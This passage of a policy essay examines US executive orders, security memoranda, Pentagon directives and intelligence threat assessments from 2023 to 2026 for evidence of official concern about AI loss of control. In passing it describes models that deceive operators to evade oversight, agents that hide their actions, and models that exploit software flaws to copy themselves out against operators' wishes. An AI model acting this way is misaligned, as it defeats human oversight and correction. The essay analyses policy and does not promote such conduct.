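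The legal scholar Victoria Nourse offers a simpler reply in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, arguing that groups such as Congress act and make decisions, so people can find a group's intent in the meaning of those decisions without imagining a collective mind. Bell, another legal scholar, argues that legislators' public explanations deserve weight because the legislature proclaimed them, whatever its members privately wanted.

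Adopted text can also influence what officials do later. Ball told Statecraft that agencies had begun citing the Action Plan to justify work it didn't directly call for. Schadlow points out that the passage on borders in the 2017 strategy gave the homeland security secretary political cover when negotiating with other departments and Congress. A sentence about loss of control could similarly help an official who wanted to fund research on it, even if the sentence's writer had been indifferent to the issue.

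But a document's wording doesn't always closely constrain what the government does. The June 2026 order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's arrangements as a de facto licensing system.

These replies seem right about institutions. They support claims such as "the department has committed itself to guarding against loss of control", but not the claim that the department's leaders personally worry about it. Officials make the same distinction, as when a director of national intelligence tells Congress that testimony on threats is not a personal view.

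### Traces of many hands

Readers can often find signs of joint drafting in the text itself. Stock phrases, which show the house style, are the easiest to spot. Frazier and Rozenshtein noticed one in the draft AI order, which opened with the administration's standard line about leading the world by refusing to stifle innovation.

Vague words are another sign, because each side can read its own position into them. Schadlow likes to ask colleagues how a "robust defense" differs from a "defense". The signed AI order contains the word "appropriate" eight times. Some of these are in its instructions on when to share assessments with AI developers and which other agencies to involve, so officials who disagreed about those questions could all accept the wording.

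Sometimes a definition doesn't fit the passage around it. One section of the order has the broad heading "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", but whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" depends only on its cyber capabilities. A model that was good at deceiving its operators but bad at hacking wouldn't count. The mismatch could be left over from an argument about scope, or the drafters may have cared only about hacking. Odd assignments of responsibility raise similar questions. Frazier and Rozenshtein couldn't see why the Treasury should lead a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and suggested that Bessent's large role in AI policy might explain it.

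Comparing versions is usually more informative. Politico published the draft order the day after Trump canceled the signing, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The drafters cut the government's time to examine a model before its release to other partners from up to 90 days to up to 30, and they added the commerce secretary above the head of a standards institute in the list of people to consult. They also made at least one smaller edit, rewording the phrase "executive departments, agencies, and components", which PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) quotes from the draft, to define "agencies".

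None of these changes shows that anyone revised their estimate of the danger. Some industry officials had wanted the period cut to 14 days, and Trump worried about losing the lead over China. Adding the commerce secretary follows the chain of command, and the new definition looks like a correction made by a lawyer.

The same caution applies to successive strategies. The 2017 strategy called China a "strategic competitor", but the 2025 one did not. Schadlow thinks the White House omitted the term to leave room for negotiation, and points to harsh passages on subsidies and supply chains that are obviously about China.

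Changes in prose style are weaker evidence of whose view a document carries. A commentary reproduced in emptywheel's *Michael Anton and the Secret National Security Strategy* (2025) suggests that Anton, a State Department official, wrote the first draft of the 2025 strategy and that Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, may have finished it or overseen its completion. The commentary gives this as a possible reason the prose on Taiwan seems merely "dutiful". But Schadlow found the language in the same passages very strong, perhaps stronger than in 2017.

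### What later evidence can recover

Interviews and memoirs can explain omissions that readers of the finished text could only guess at. Schadlow says the 2017 strategy left out climate change because it wasn't a priority for Trump. She couldn't say whether North Korea was left out in 2025 deliberately or because nobody had asked the right person to check, although she leaned toward thinking the administration wanted to keep its options open. If an experienced drafter can't tell why a topic is missing, outsiders should be cautious about inferring officials' views from the lack of a paragraph about AI.

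People who describe their own work also have reasons to make it look good. Ball has defended the much-maligned review process both in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and in the interview. Documents from the time can also be slanted. Solan, writing about statutes, notes the complaint that people may plant material in the legislative record to influence judges later.

Leaked drafts let readers check what insiders say. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks and another official had pushed for the clause about licensing, and that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework. The leaked May draft already contained both, with the licensing clause in identical wording. Sacks may have won these points earlier, or the source may have given him too much credit. A reader with only the news story could easily have concluded that they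 were late concessions. Often there is no text to check. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, for example, describes a draft order for a self-regulatory body for AI companies from the accounts of two people who had seen it.

Records requests are slow and tend to miss the most useful papers. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified material and many internal deliberations, which would usually include an agency's comments on a draft. The act doesn't cover the National Security Council, and under the Presidential Records Act the public generally can't request White House records until five years after a president leaves office, which is 2034 for the current administration. Comments showing who argued for or against a sentence on loss of control may therefore stay hidden until long after the policy has changed.

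Some evidence is unavailable because it is classified. The June 2026 order set up a classified process for deciding which models it covers. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the resulting system remained confidential. In mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework, and Conner listed which models it covers and who may see it among the open questions.

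Secrecy probably also skews the public record toward general claims. Officials can safely publish a statement that AI systems may act against their operators, because researchers often say the same. A finding that the government's current controls would fail is much more sensitive, because an enemy could exploit it. If all three agencies in the example accepted both claims, they might still publish only the first.

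## Reading presidential orders and defense directives

Presidents publish many of their directives on AI because companies and large numbers of officials have to follow them. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both signed several that touch on controlling AI, and Trump's defense secretary added a strategy memo in January 2026. When reading these texts, it is safer to ask who is supposed to control what, and which office has to act, than to ask what "the government" believes, because many people drafted them.

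### Deception in a definition

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose AI model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of how a model could pose such a risk: by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

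The weapons and cyberattack examples describe misuse. The last example is less clear, because "permitting" leaves open whether the model or its user is doing the evading. "Human control" makes more sense if the model is evading it. The wording could also cover a company that uses a model to hide fraud from regulators, but a human would still control that model. An ordinary fault also wouldn't explain deception, so the passage counts as describing a system with goals of its own.

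The order reached the second level of engagement by listing this among the serious risks, treating the threat as possible without estimating its likelihood. It also took some steps toward planning. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, to make developers report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. But the interim reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, regardless of a model's ability to deceive.

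The phrase about evasion is better evidence that officials took loss of control seriously than boilerplate about human control is, since a skeptical White House would have had little reason to add it. If, for example, the phrase had a 40 percent chance of appearing when the staff in charge took the risk seriously and a 10 percent chance when they didn't, the likelihood ratio would be 4. A reader who initially thought there was a 30 percent chance that the staff took it seriously would then raise that to 63 percent.

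That estimate is about White House staff. Defense and intelligence officials only had to accept the phrase, and many may have done so without much thought, because the reporting duty fell on companies and the Commerce Department. Commerce copied the definition into a proposed rule in September 2024, which adds almost no evidence of officials' views.

### Biden's memorandum and Sullivan's forecasts

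On October 24, 2024, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, addressed to the national security agencies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it in the entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* as applying mainly to government, not companies.

The memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their public release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological threats.

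An agent that carries out malicious behavior autonomously may still be following a criminal's instructions, so that test was only partly about loss of control. The NSA and the Energy Department were assigned misuse, while a civilian institute was assigned the items closest to loss of control. Defense and intelligence officials may have cared less about those items, or the choice could equally be explained by the institute's existing testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers.

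A framework that accompanied the memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, published before ChatGPT's release, had made the same commitment in nearly the same words, so the framework mostly shows that its drafters kept an existing policy. The rule also guards against a machine acting on a false alarm, a much older fear than an AI pursuing its own goals.

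Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University and described a spectrum of expert forecasts. At one end, experts expected AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially and building on themselves, perhaps well within the decade. At the other, they thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that the important work would be applying existing systems. Sullivan called this degree of uncertainty unprecedented and said he had to prepare the government for every scenario along the spectrum.

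Sullivan planned without estimating likelihood. This was probably sensible, but it means that his preparations for rapid progress don't show that he expected it. His spectrum also described how fast AI would improve, not whether it would follow instructions.

Sullivan was more definite about the practical value of safety rules. He argued that they would help agencies adopt AI faster, because people are slow to use systems they don't trust. He pointed out that safety standards had allowed trains to run faster in the early days of the railroads. An official could accept this argument without being worried about an AI escaping.

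### Rescission and the AI Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of Biden's other directives in a single order. He would almost certainly have done so whatever his staff thought of its clause on deception, so the rescission is very weak evidence of officials' views on loss of control. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models. Even so, Memorandum 25 formally remained in force for more than 16 months of Trump's term.

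The AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented AI as a race for global dominance and called for dismantling regulatory barriers. It also addressed research on control and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. The plan argued that developers often can't explain why an advanced model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behavior hard to predict, so the model is hard to use in defense and other fields where lives are at stake. The plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a program on interpretability, "AI control systems" and robustness against attack, in partnership with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute.

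AI safety researchers use "AI control" narrowly, to mean methods of preventing a model from causing harm even if it is actively trying to get around them. The plan didn't define the term. Ball, its main author, has written a good deal about AI safety and may have intended this sense. An engineer who hadn't read that literature would probably take the term to mean the controls on a machine.

The plan justifies the research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use, a reason that fits a faulty machine at least as well as a scheming one. Its separate recommendations on evaluating national security risks from advanced models focus on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The research passage still reaches the fourth level of engagement for unpredictable AI because it proposes a program and names an agency to lead it, but it is ambiguous evidence about loss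 of control in particular.

### The risks of imperfect alignment

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo setting out the department's AI strategy. In one sentence, he told staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On a quick reading, he seems to admit that AI systems may not do what their operators intend and that he has decided to field them anyway.

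That reading has some support. Among AI researchers, "alignment" normally means the absence of misalignment, and Hegseth's statement that one risk outweighs another implies that both exist. The memo also set a goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to discover how they misbehave. But when the Pentagon knowingly accepts a risk, it usually names the people who may accept it. Its rules on autonomous weapons, for example, require three senior officials to approve a system before development and three to approve it again before fielding. The memo named nobody to judge whether a model was aligned well enough.

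Officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices. Much of the memo is about removing bureaucratic obstacles, including slow approvals for data sharing, testing and contracting. It also set up a board that could waive requirements not fixed by law. In that context, "imperfect alignment" might mean starting a project before every office has agreed to it.

"Alignment" in the memo doesn't mean alignment with political values, because Hegseth wasn't accepting any imperfection there. The memo rejected models with ideological "tuning", and he ordered benchmarks for objectivity and made them a main criterion for buying models. He also didn't want companies' usage policies to restrict how the models were used. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the memo required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

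The sentence on alignment may also be a slogan. Hegseth wrote in the memo that speed wins and that readers should approach trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war. When he wanted something done, he set a deadline, such as 180 days for the new contract language. He set no deadline or measure for the sentence on alignment, and he didn't say at what point the balance of risks would reverse.

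Someone who knew the technical term probably used it in a slogan about speed, and readers in the department could take it either way. The sentence then reaches the second level of engagement at most, because it ranks two risks without indicating the size of either. It also isn't clear that the risk is loss of control. "Imperfect" fits the shop's chatbot that closes complaints without solving them better than it fits a system that nobody can shut down.

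The sentence might even be evidence that leaders did not regard loss of control as a real threat. Suppose leaders who did had a 10 percent chance of publishing it, and leaders who didn't had a 20 percent chance. A reader who initially put the probability that leaders saw a real threat at 30 percent would then lower it to about 18 percent. However, someone who feared the technology but feared a Chinese lead more could have written the sentence sincerely, so the two chances of publishing it may well be equal.

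Hegseth and Sullivan both wanted the military to adopt AI quickly. They disagreed about whether safety work helps or hinders adoption, and this disagreement doesn't depend on how dangerous either man thinks AI is.

### Two kinds of control in NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced Memorandum 25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders defense and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial AI faster and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines each of those words.

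NSPM-11 defines a system as controllable if people can watch how it runs and what it produces, and can "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. These definitions come close to the main ideas of AI safety. A system that is uncontrollable in this sense meets the looser definitions of loss of control, and a system that nobody can steer may end up misaligned.

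The next sentence of NSPM-11 addresses a different issue by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* applies the exception for approval to all of these acts, while in the memorandum it may apply only to modification. Either way, the aim is to stop outsiders from interfering with a system that works.

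Either of these requirements can be violated without violating the other. If a military planning agent hides some of its actions from the officers using it, they can't monitor it, so it isn't controllable. But no outsider has interfered, so nobody has broken the rule against disabling systems. If a well-behaved agent has a remote off switch that its vendor can operate, the officers can still monitor and correct it, so it is controllable, but the switch violates the rule. "Control" means operators' control over a machine in the first case and the government's control over its suppliers in the second.

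The two can also conflict. If a vendor discovers after delivery that its model deceives operators, it might want to withdraw the model, but the supplier clause would leave that decision to the government. Officials might approve within minutes, but if they were slow or didn't believe the vendor, it could not withdraw the model on its own as a safeguard.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz trace the supplier clause to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded to use the model for all lawful purposes, then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. According to Vinh Nguyen, the dispute was partly over who controls a deployed system, and the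 clause settles that question in the government's favor.

A keyword search for "control" in NSPM-11 would miss the supplier clause, which has most to do with who controls whom. The word and its derivatives appear only four times in the memorandum. Three of these are "controllable" or "controllability". The fourth is in the definition of the chain of command as the line of people through whom "authority, direction, and control" runs, which is about superiors and subordinates.

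The definitions of controllability and steerability are harder to sort. The controllability definition includes no reason why a system might need correcting, so under the rule for ambiguous passages it counts as describing a faulty machine. Steerability is a closer call because its definition refers to a system pursuing objectives. But people give the system those objectives, and the definition doesn't refer to it acquiring others. Two careful coders could easily disagree, and "unclear" seems the fairest label.

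Other parts of the text suggest that the drafters were thinking mostly of malfunctions and attacks. They defined an AI incident as an intentional or unintentional loss of performance or data, with malfunctions and adversarial attacks as examples. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal might not fit this definition, because it wouldn't necessarily lose any performance.

Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the language to be about how systems behave. In Nguyen's reading, a system must be "controllable when it drifts", and operators must be able to cut it off as soon as something goes wrong. This reading is slightly stronger than the definition, which requires corrective action but does not specify shutdown. It is some evidence of how people who have worked in these agencies will understand the requirement, though "drift" usually means a gradual decline in accuracy,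 not a system resisting control.

The requirement is probably weak evidence that officials fear loss of control. A general who had never considered that possibility would still want systems that troops could monitor and correct. The word "steerability" is more informative because it is newer and more specialized, and someone involved in the drafting had evidently thought about how training shapes what a model pursues.

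### The research clause and the classified annex

Section 5(d) of NSPM-11 tells agencies to prioritize research and development on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This is stronger than the Action Plan's passage on control because it is an order, not a recommendation. The section also covers the research that someone worried about loss of control would want, such as better ways to monitor a model or correct the goals it has learned.

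The clause is vaguer than most of the instructions around it. Eleven provisions of the memorandum set deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but Section 5(d) sets none, and it makes every agency responsible without putting one in charge. It also calls for making AI controllable without specifying what might make it uncontrollable, so an agency could comply by making a drone's navigation software more reliable. The budget would have to show whether anyone paid for research aimed at loss of control.

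Under another provision, a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. It could frankly discuss AI systems escaping control, or it could equally be about intelligence targets, data centers or offensive cyber operations. The annex's existence doesn't make it more likely that officials fear loss of control, but it does make the subject's absence from the public text weaker evidence that they don't.

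A more promising source is the joint strategy for AI risk management that NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to produce by October 3. Its stated purpose is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of critical AI systems, which are computer security terms. If the agencies also wrote about systems acting against their operators, that would be fairly strong evidence that they were concerned about loss of control, because NSPM-11 didn't require them to address it.

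### Rewriting the rules for autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, again within 90 days. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Officials must now review it every year, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it had never had a fixed review cycle before.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People often describe this as a requirement for human control of weapons, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that it doesn't mean manual control. US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and a weapon may select and attack targets without further human intervention, provided that people have decided how, when, where and why to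 use it.

The directive's safeguards are more concrete than anything in the presidential texts. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. If the weapon changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior officials' approvals for urgent military need, but the 2026 defense authorization act requires the department to tell Congress when that happens.

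One stated purpose of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the directive, is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The 2012 version described these failures more specifically. According to FAS, its list of causes included jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It also called for designs that minimized failures leading to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Here "loss of control" has its older military meaning, which is that an enemy takes over the weapon.

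Directive 3000.09 is therefore strong evidence that the Pentagon takes malfunctions and hijacking seriously. It has required paperwork, tests and review by senior officials since long before the current debate about AI. It contains little about systems with goals of their own, but it requires weapons to comply with the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. That ability would help against a misaligned weapon, whether or not the principle was written with misalignment in mind.

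The directive also doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that isn't a weapon. It wouldn't have applied to the AI agents that entered outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, even if the Pentagon had owned them.

In late July, the Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the September 3 deadline and, if he did, what the new version contains. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so Congress might learn of a revision before the public does.

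NSPM-11's order to update the directive could justify either a looser version or a stricter one. It requires Hegseth to make the update consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes both removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and ensuring that systems are controllable. The new version must also ensure that the AI systems the department adopts "respect the chain of command". That requirement might be meant to prevent a weapon from ignoring orders, but after the Anthropic dispute it might equally be meant to exclude a model whose maker has set it to refuse some of them.

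Outsiders mostly worried about haste. In a June letter, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense and Nguyen's coauthor on the assessment, was calmer. He said people already expected an update and it made sense given the pace of technological change, but everything would depend on the substance.

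### Selecting models by their hacking ability

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the AI order he had put off in May, three days before NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service explained the order to Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses "controlling" in another sense, to mean government oversight of what companies release.

Under the order, officials use classified tests of cyber capability to select models for voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new route for attack. The order also calls for prosecuting criminals who use AI, and nearly all of this concerns misuse.

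Screening for hacking ability may still catch some models that could escape. A model would usually need to find and exploit software weaknesses to copy itself to an outside server against its operators' wishes, and the tests measure that ability. But they only measure what a model can do when asked. The order doesn't require the different tests needed to learn whether a model would try to escape unasked. Participation is also voluntary, so the developer of a worrying model could decline to take part.

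### Less safety or more caution

The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in focus from AI safety under Biden's order (for example, building human values into systems) to AI security (protection from external threats such as cyberattacks). Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association's magazine, sees a change in the opposite direction. He writes that the administration first gave AI companies a fairly free hand, then adopted "a more cautious, custodial stance" in June 2026.

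These claims are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The June 2026 order covers less than the October 2023 executive order, which named models that evade human control, but more than federal policy did in January 2025, when Trump was throwing out Biden's rules. The government can be more cautious than it was in January 2025 and still worry about fewer kinds of danger than it did in 2023.

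Klare lists evidence of "rogue behavior" by advanced models among the reasons for the new caution, which would make the June texts a response to something like loss of control. But the two causes he describes in detail are the Anthropic dispute and the hacking skill of the company's Mythos model. The supplier clause clearly reflects the first, and the cyber tests reflect the second. Nothing in either text is as clearly a response to models circumventing their safeguards. The incidents in which agents entered outside systems happened in July and August, too late to have influenced either text.

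The shift from safety to security describes the executive order better than it describes the memorandum. The memorandum orders research on steerability, which drafters interested only in security would probably not have included, because steerability isn't protection from external threats. Horowitz finds more continuity than change between NSPM-11 and the Biden memorandum it replaced. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see a dramatic break and that the memorandum emphasized the right things about testing, steerability and controllability.

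Others read the same text as a retreat. The privacy group EPIC states this view in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. They are right about the emphasis, since Trump complains in the memorandum about bureaucracy that slowed adoption, and he rescinded both Memorandum 25 and the guidance associated with it.

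The most likely explanation for the mixture is that drafters wanted fast adoption and thought controllable systems would help them get it. Nguyen says NSPM-11 treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. That is almost exactly what Sullivan argued in 2024, and it is rather far from Hegseth's sentence on alignment. Administrations of both parties have now ordered work on keeping AI under its operators' control. Both justified that work as a way to use more AI, so neither had to claim that AI might escape.

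### Directives after June 2026

Trump signed NSPM-12 on June 12. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, it replaces directives from 1990 and 2022 on protecting the government's most sensitive computer systems and gives the NSA more authority over those systems. These changes could make it harder for an AI agent to break in, but they are ordinary defenses against intruders.

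On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A one-page Pentagon memo of November 30 set the timetable. Its main milestones include new career fields for robotics, talks with Congress about legal authorities and the nomination of a commander by January 7, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027.

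None of those milestones is about keeping autonomous systems under control. This is very weak evidence of a lack of concern, because a one-page timetable would probably leave the subject out even if the people who wrote it were very worried about it. The command is meant to put large numbers of unmanned systems into service, which makes the rewriting of Directive 3000.09 more important.

The table below sorts the main documents. The level of engagement covers only AI loss of control, so a detailed plan against hackers or vendors doesn't count.

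| Document | Who controls what | Level of engagement | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | People over models that may deceive them | States that it is possible; plans only through general reporting duties | AI developers and the Commerce Department |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (October 2024) | People over models that may act maliciously on their own; the president over nuclear weapons | Plans tests that partly cover it | AI Safety Institute |
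| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Users over unpredictable models | Plans research that could cover it | DARPA and two civilian partners |
| Pentagon memo (January 2026) | Unclear for "alignment"; elsewhere, the department over vendors' terms | At most, states that misalignment is possible | Pentagon offices and vendors |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Government over access to models that are good at hacking | None | NSA, Treasury and developers who volunteer |
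| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Operators over systems; government over suppliers and adversaries; commanders over subordinates | Plans for controllable systems without naming the threat | All national security agencies |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Commanders and operators over weapons | Plans for malfunctions, not for systems with ends of their own | Weapons developers, testers, commanders and senior Pentagon officials |

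## Reading intelligence threat assessments

Unlike a directive, a threat assessment is supposed to state what intelligence agencies believe, and the agencies have standard terms for how likely something is. The best-known public example is the US Annual Threat Assessment. Its March 2026 edition contains two sentences about keeping AI under human control, but the agencies wrote them quite differently from their judgments about China or terrorism.

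### How the agencies mark likelihood

Congress has required the assessment since passing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, prepares it with all the intelligence agencies and some other parts of government. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls the latest edition its official evaluation of threats to Americans and their interests. It focuses mainly on the coming year and uses information available by March 14, 2026. The council offers policymakers more detail in classified settings.

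Intelligence analysts' vocabulary for likelihood grew out of a misunderstanding. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced it, had meant about a 65 percent chance. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Kent told the story in a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", in which he proposed tying words such as "probable" to ranges of odds and keeping "possible" for events to which analysts couldn't attach odds at all.

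Intelligence Community Directive 203, the agencies' current analytic standard, divides likelihood into seven bands. "Likely" and "probable" mean 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. "Could" and "may" aren't on the scale. Analysts state their confidence separately, because they can judge an event likely on thin evidence or unlikely on good evidence. The directive also requires them to stay independent of political considerations, distinguish evidence from judgment, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones.

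### Two sentences about control

The 2026 edition covers AI in a short chapter on technology, alongside quantum computing. Most of the AI passage explains what AI is, why advanced chips matter and how China is trying to catch up. The agencies remarked that global interest in AI shows no sign of slowing, then called it "essential" for humans to "maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". They also listed military and intelligence applications, including targeting, weapons design, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles. They said these carry risks and need "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment.

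The table compares these sentences with judgments from other parts of the assessment.

| Subject | Who would act | Likelihood | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeking unification with Taiwan short of conflict | Beijing | "probably" | 2026 |
| Improving missiles and counterspace weapons | China, Russia and North Korea | "almost certainly" | next five years |
| Trying to rebuild its ranks | ISIS in Syria | "probably" | not given |
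| Human control of "the machines and how AI is used" | nobody named | not given | not given |
| "Risk of AI autonomy" | nobody named | not given | before broad deployment |

"Essential" expresses importance, not probability. A parent can think it essential to keep bleach away from a toddler without expecting the toddler to drink it. The sentence is also advice, which intelligence analysts normally leave to policymakers, and no later event could prove it wrong. By contrast, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 would prove the agencies' judgment on Taiwan wrong.

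The missing likelihoods reveal little, though, because the words "probably" and "likely" never appear in the technology chapter. The agencies state as plain fact, for example, that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The chapter reads like an introduction to the subject, so there is no sign that analysts tried and failed to estimate the chance of AI escaping control. The missing confidence levels reveal even less, because the judgments about Taiwan, missiles and ISIS in the table also lack them.

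Under the rules for sorting passages about control, neither sentence counts as describing a system with its own goals. The first covers both machines and the people who use them, so it is partly about misuse. The second comes closer, because "AI autonomy" suggests a system acting without instructions. But a drone that picks the wrong target would also fit that description, and the proposed remedy is better engineering. The second sentence reaches the second level of engagement because it states that the risk exists, while the first does little more than mention it.

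The agencies also listed their top concerns for the US homeland: organized crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. AI isn't on the list. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) still treats AI as a major subtheme of the assessment. The technology chapter does come before the ones on war, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but much of its material on AI is about who leads in the technology and how armies use it. AI can be a "top threat" in that sense without any loss of control.

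### How the wording changed from 2023

Earlier editions also covered AI, but the line about humans keeping control of the machines appears to be new in 2026. In 2023 the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms, protect privacy and prevent dangerous outcomes. In 2024 they gave a milder warning, that the pace made it challenging to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics, and dropped the phrase about dangerous outcomes.

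The change in wording between those two editions is a poor guide to whether the government as a whole had become less worried about loss of control, and possibly to whether the analysts had. Between the two editions, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included a clause about models evading human control. The White House was adding language about loss of control while the intelligence agencies were trimming the closest language they had.

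In 2025 the agencies wrote about AI largely as something China wanted. They judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its military "probably" planned to use language models for deception and fake news. These judgments name an actor and give a likelihood, while the 2026 sentences about control do neither. The Defense Intelligence Agency's own 2025 assessment, quoted in beSpacific's *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, put AI first in a list of seven technologies that were transforming conflict.

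A drafter must have decided to include the 2026 line, since it wasn't copied from the previous year. That makes it slightly better evidence than an inherited phrase. But the agencies had also given AI its own chapter opening, and people tend to add a remark about human control when they introduce AI to a general audience. The agencies didn't explain the addition, although their own standards ask them to explain changes in their judgments, perhaps because they didn't consider it a judgment.

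### What Gabbard told Congress

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18, 2026. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said it would be critical for humans to keep control over the uses of AI and over "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

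The first half of Gabbard's sentence closely follows the published assessment, but the second half is new and considerably more alarming. The sentence probably belongs with passages about systems pursuing ends of their own, because "threaten" suggests more than a fault, though people also say that storms threaten. It could conceivably refer to Chinese autonomous weapons, but Gabbard spoke of "humans" staying in control, not Americans, and a Chinese drone that obeys its commander is under human control. A strict coder could reasonably mark the sentence unclear. Because Gabbard said "may", it stays at the second level of engagement.

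The wording was scripted. It also appears in the written statement that Gabbard (2026) prepared for the Senate, and she repeated it almost exactly to the House Intelligence Committee the next day (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). The three versions count as one piece of evidence because they come from the same script.

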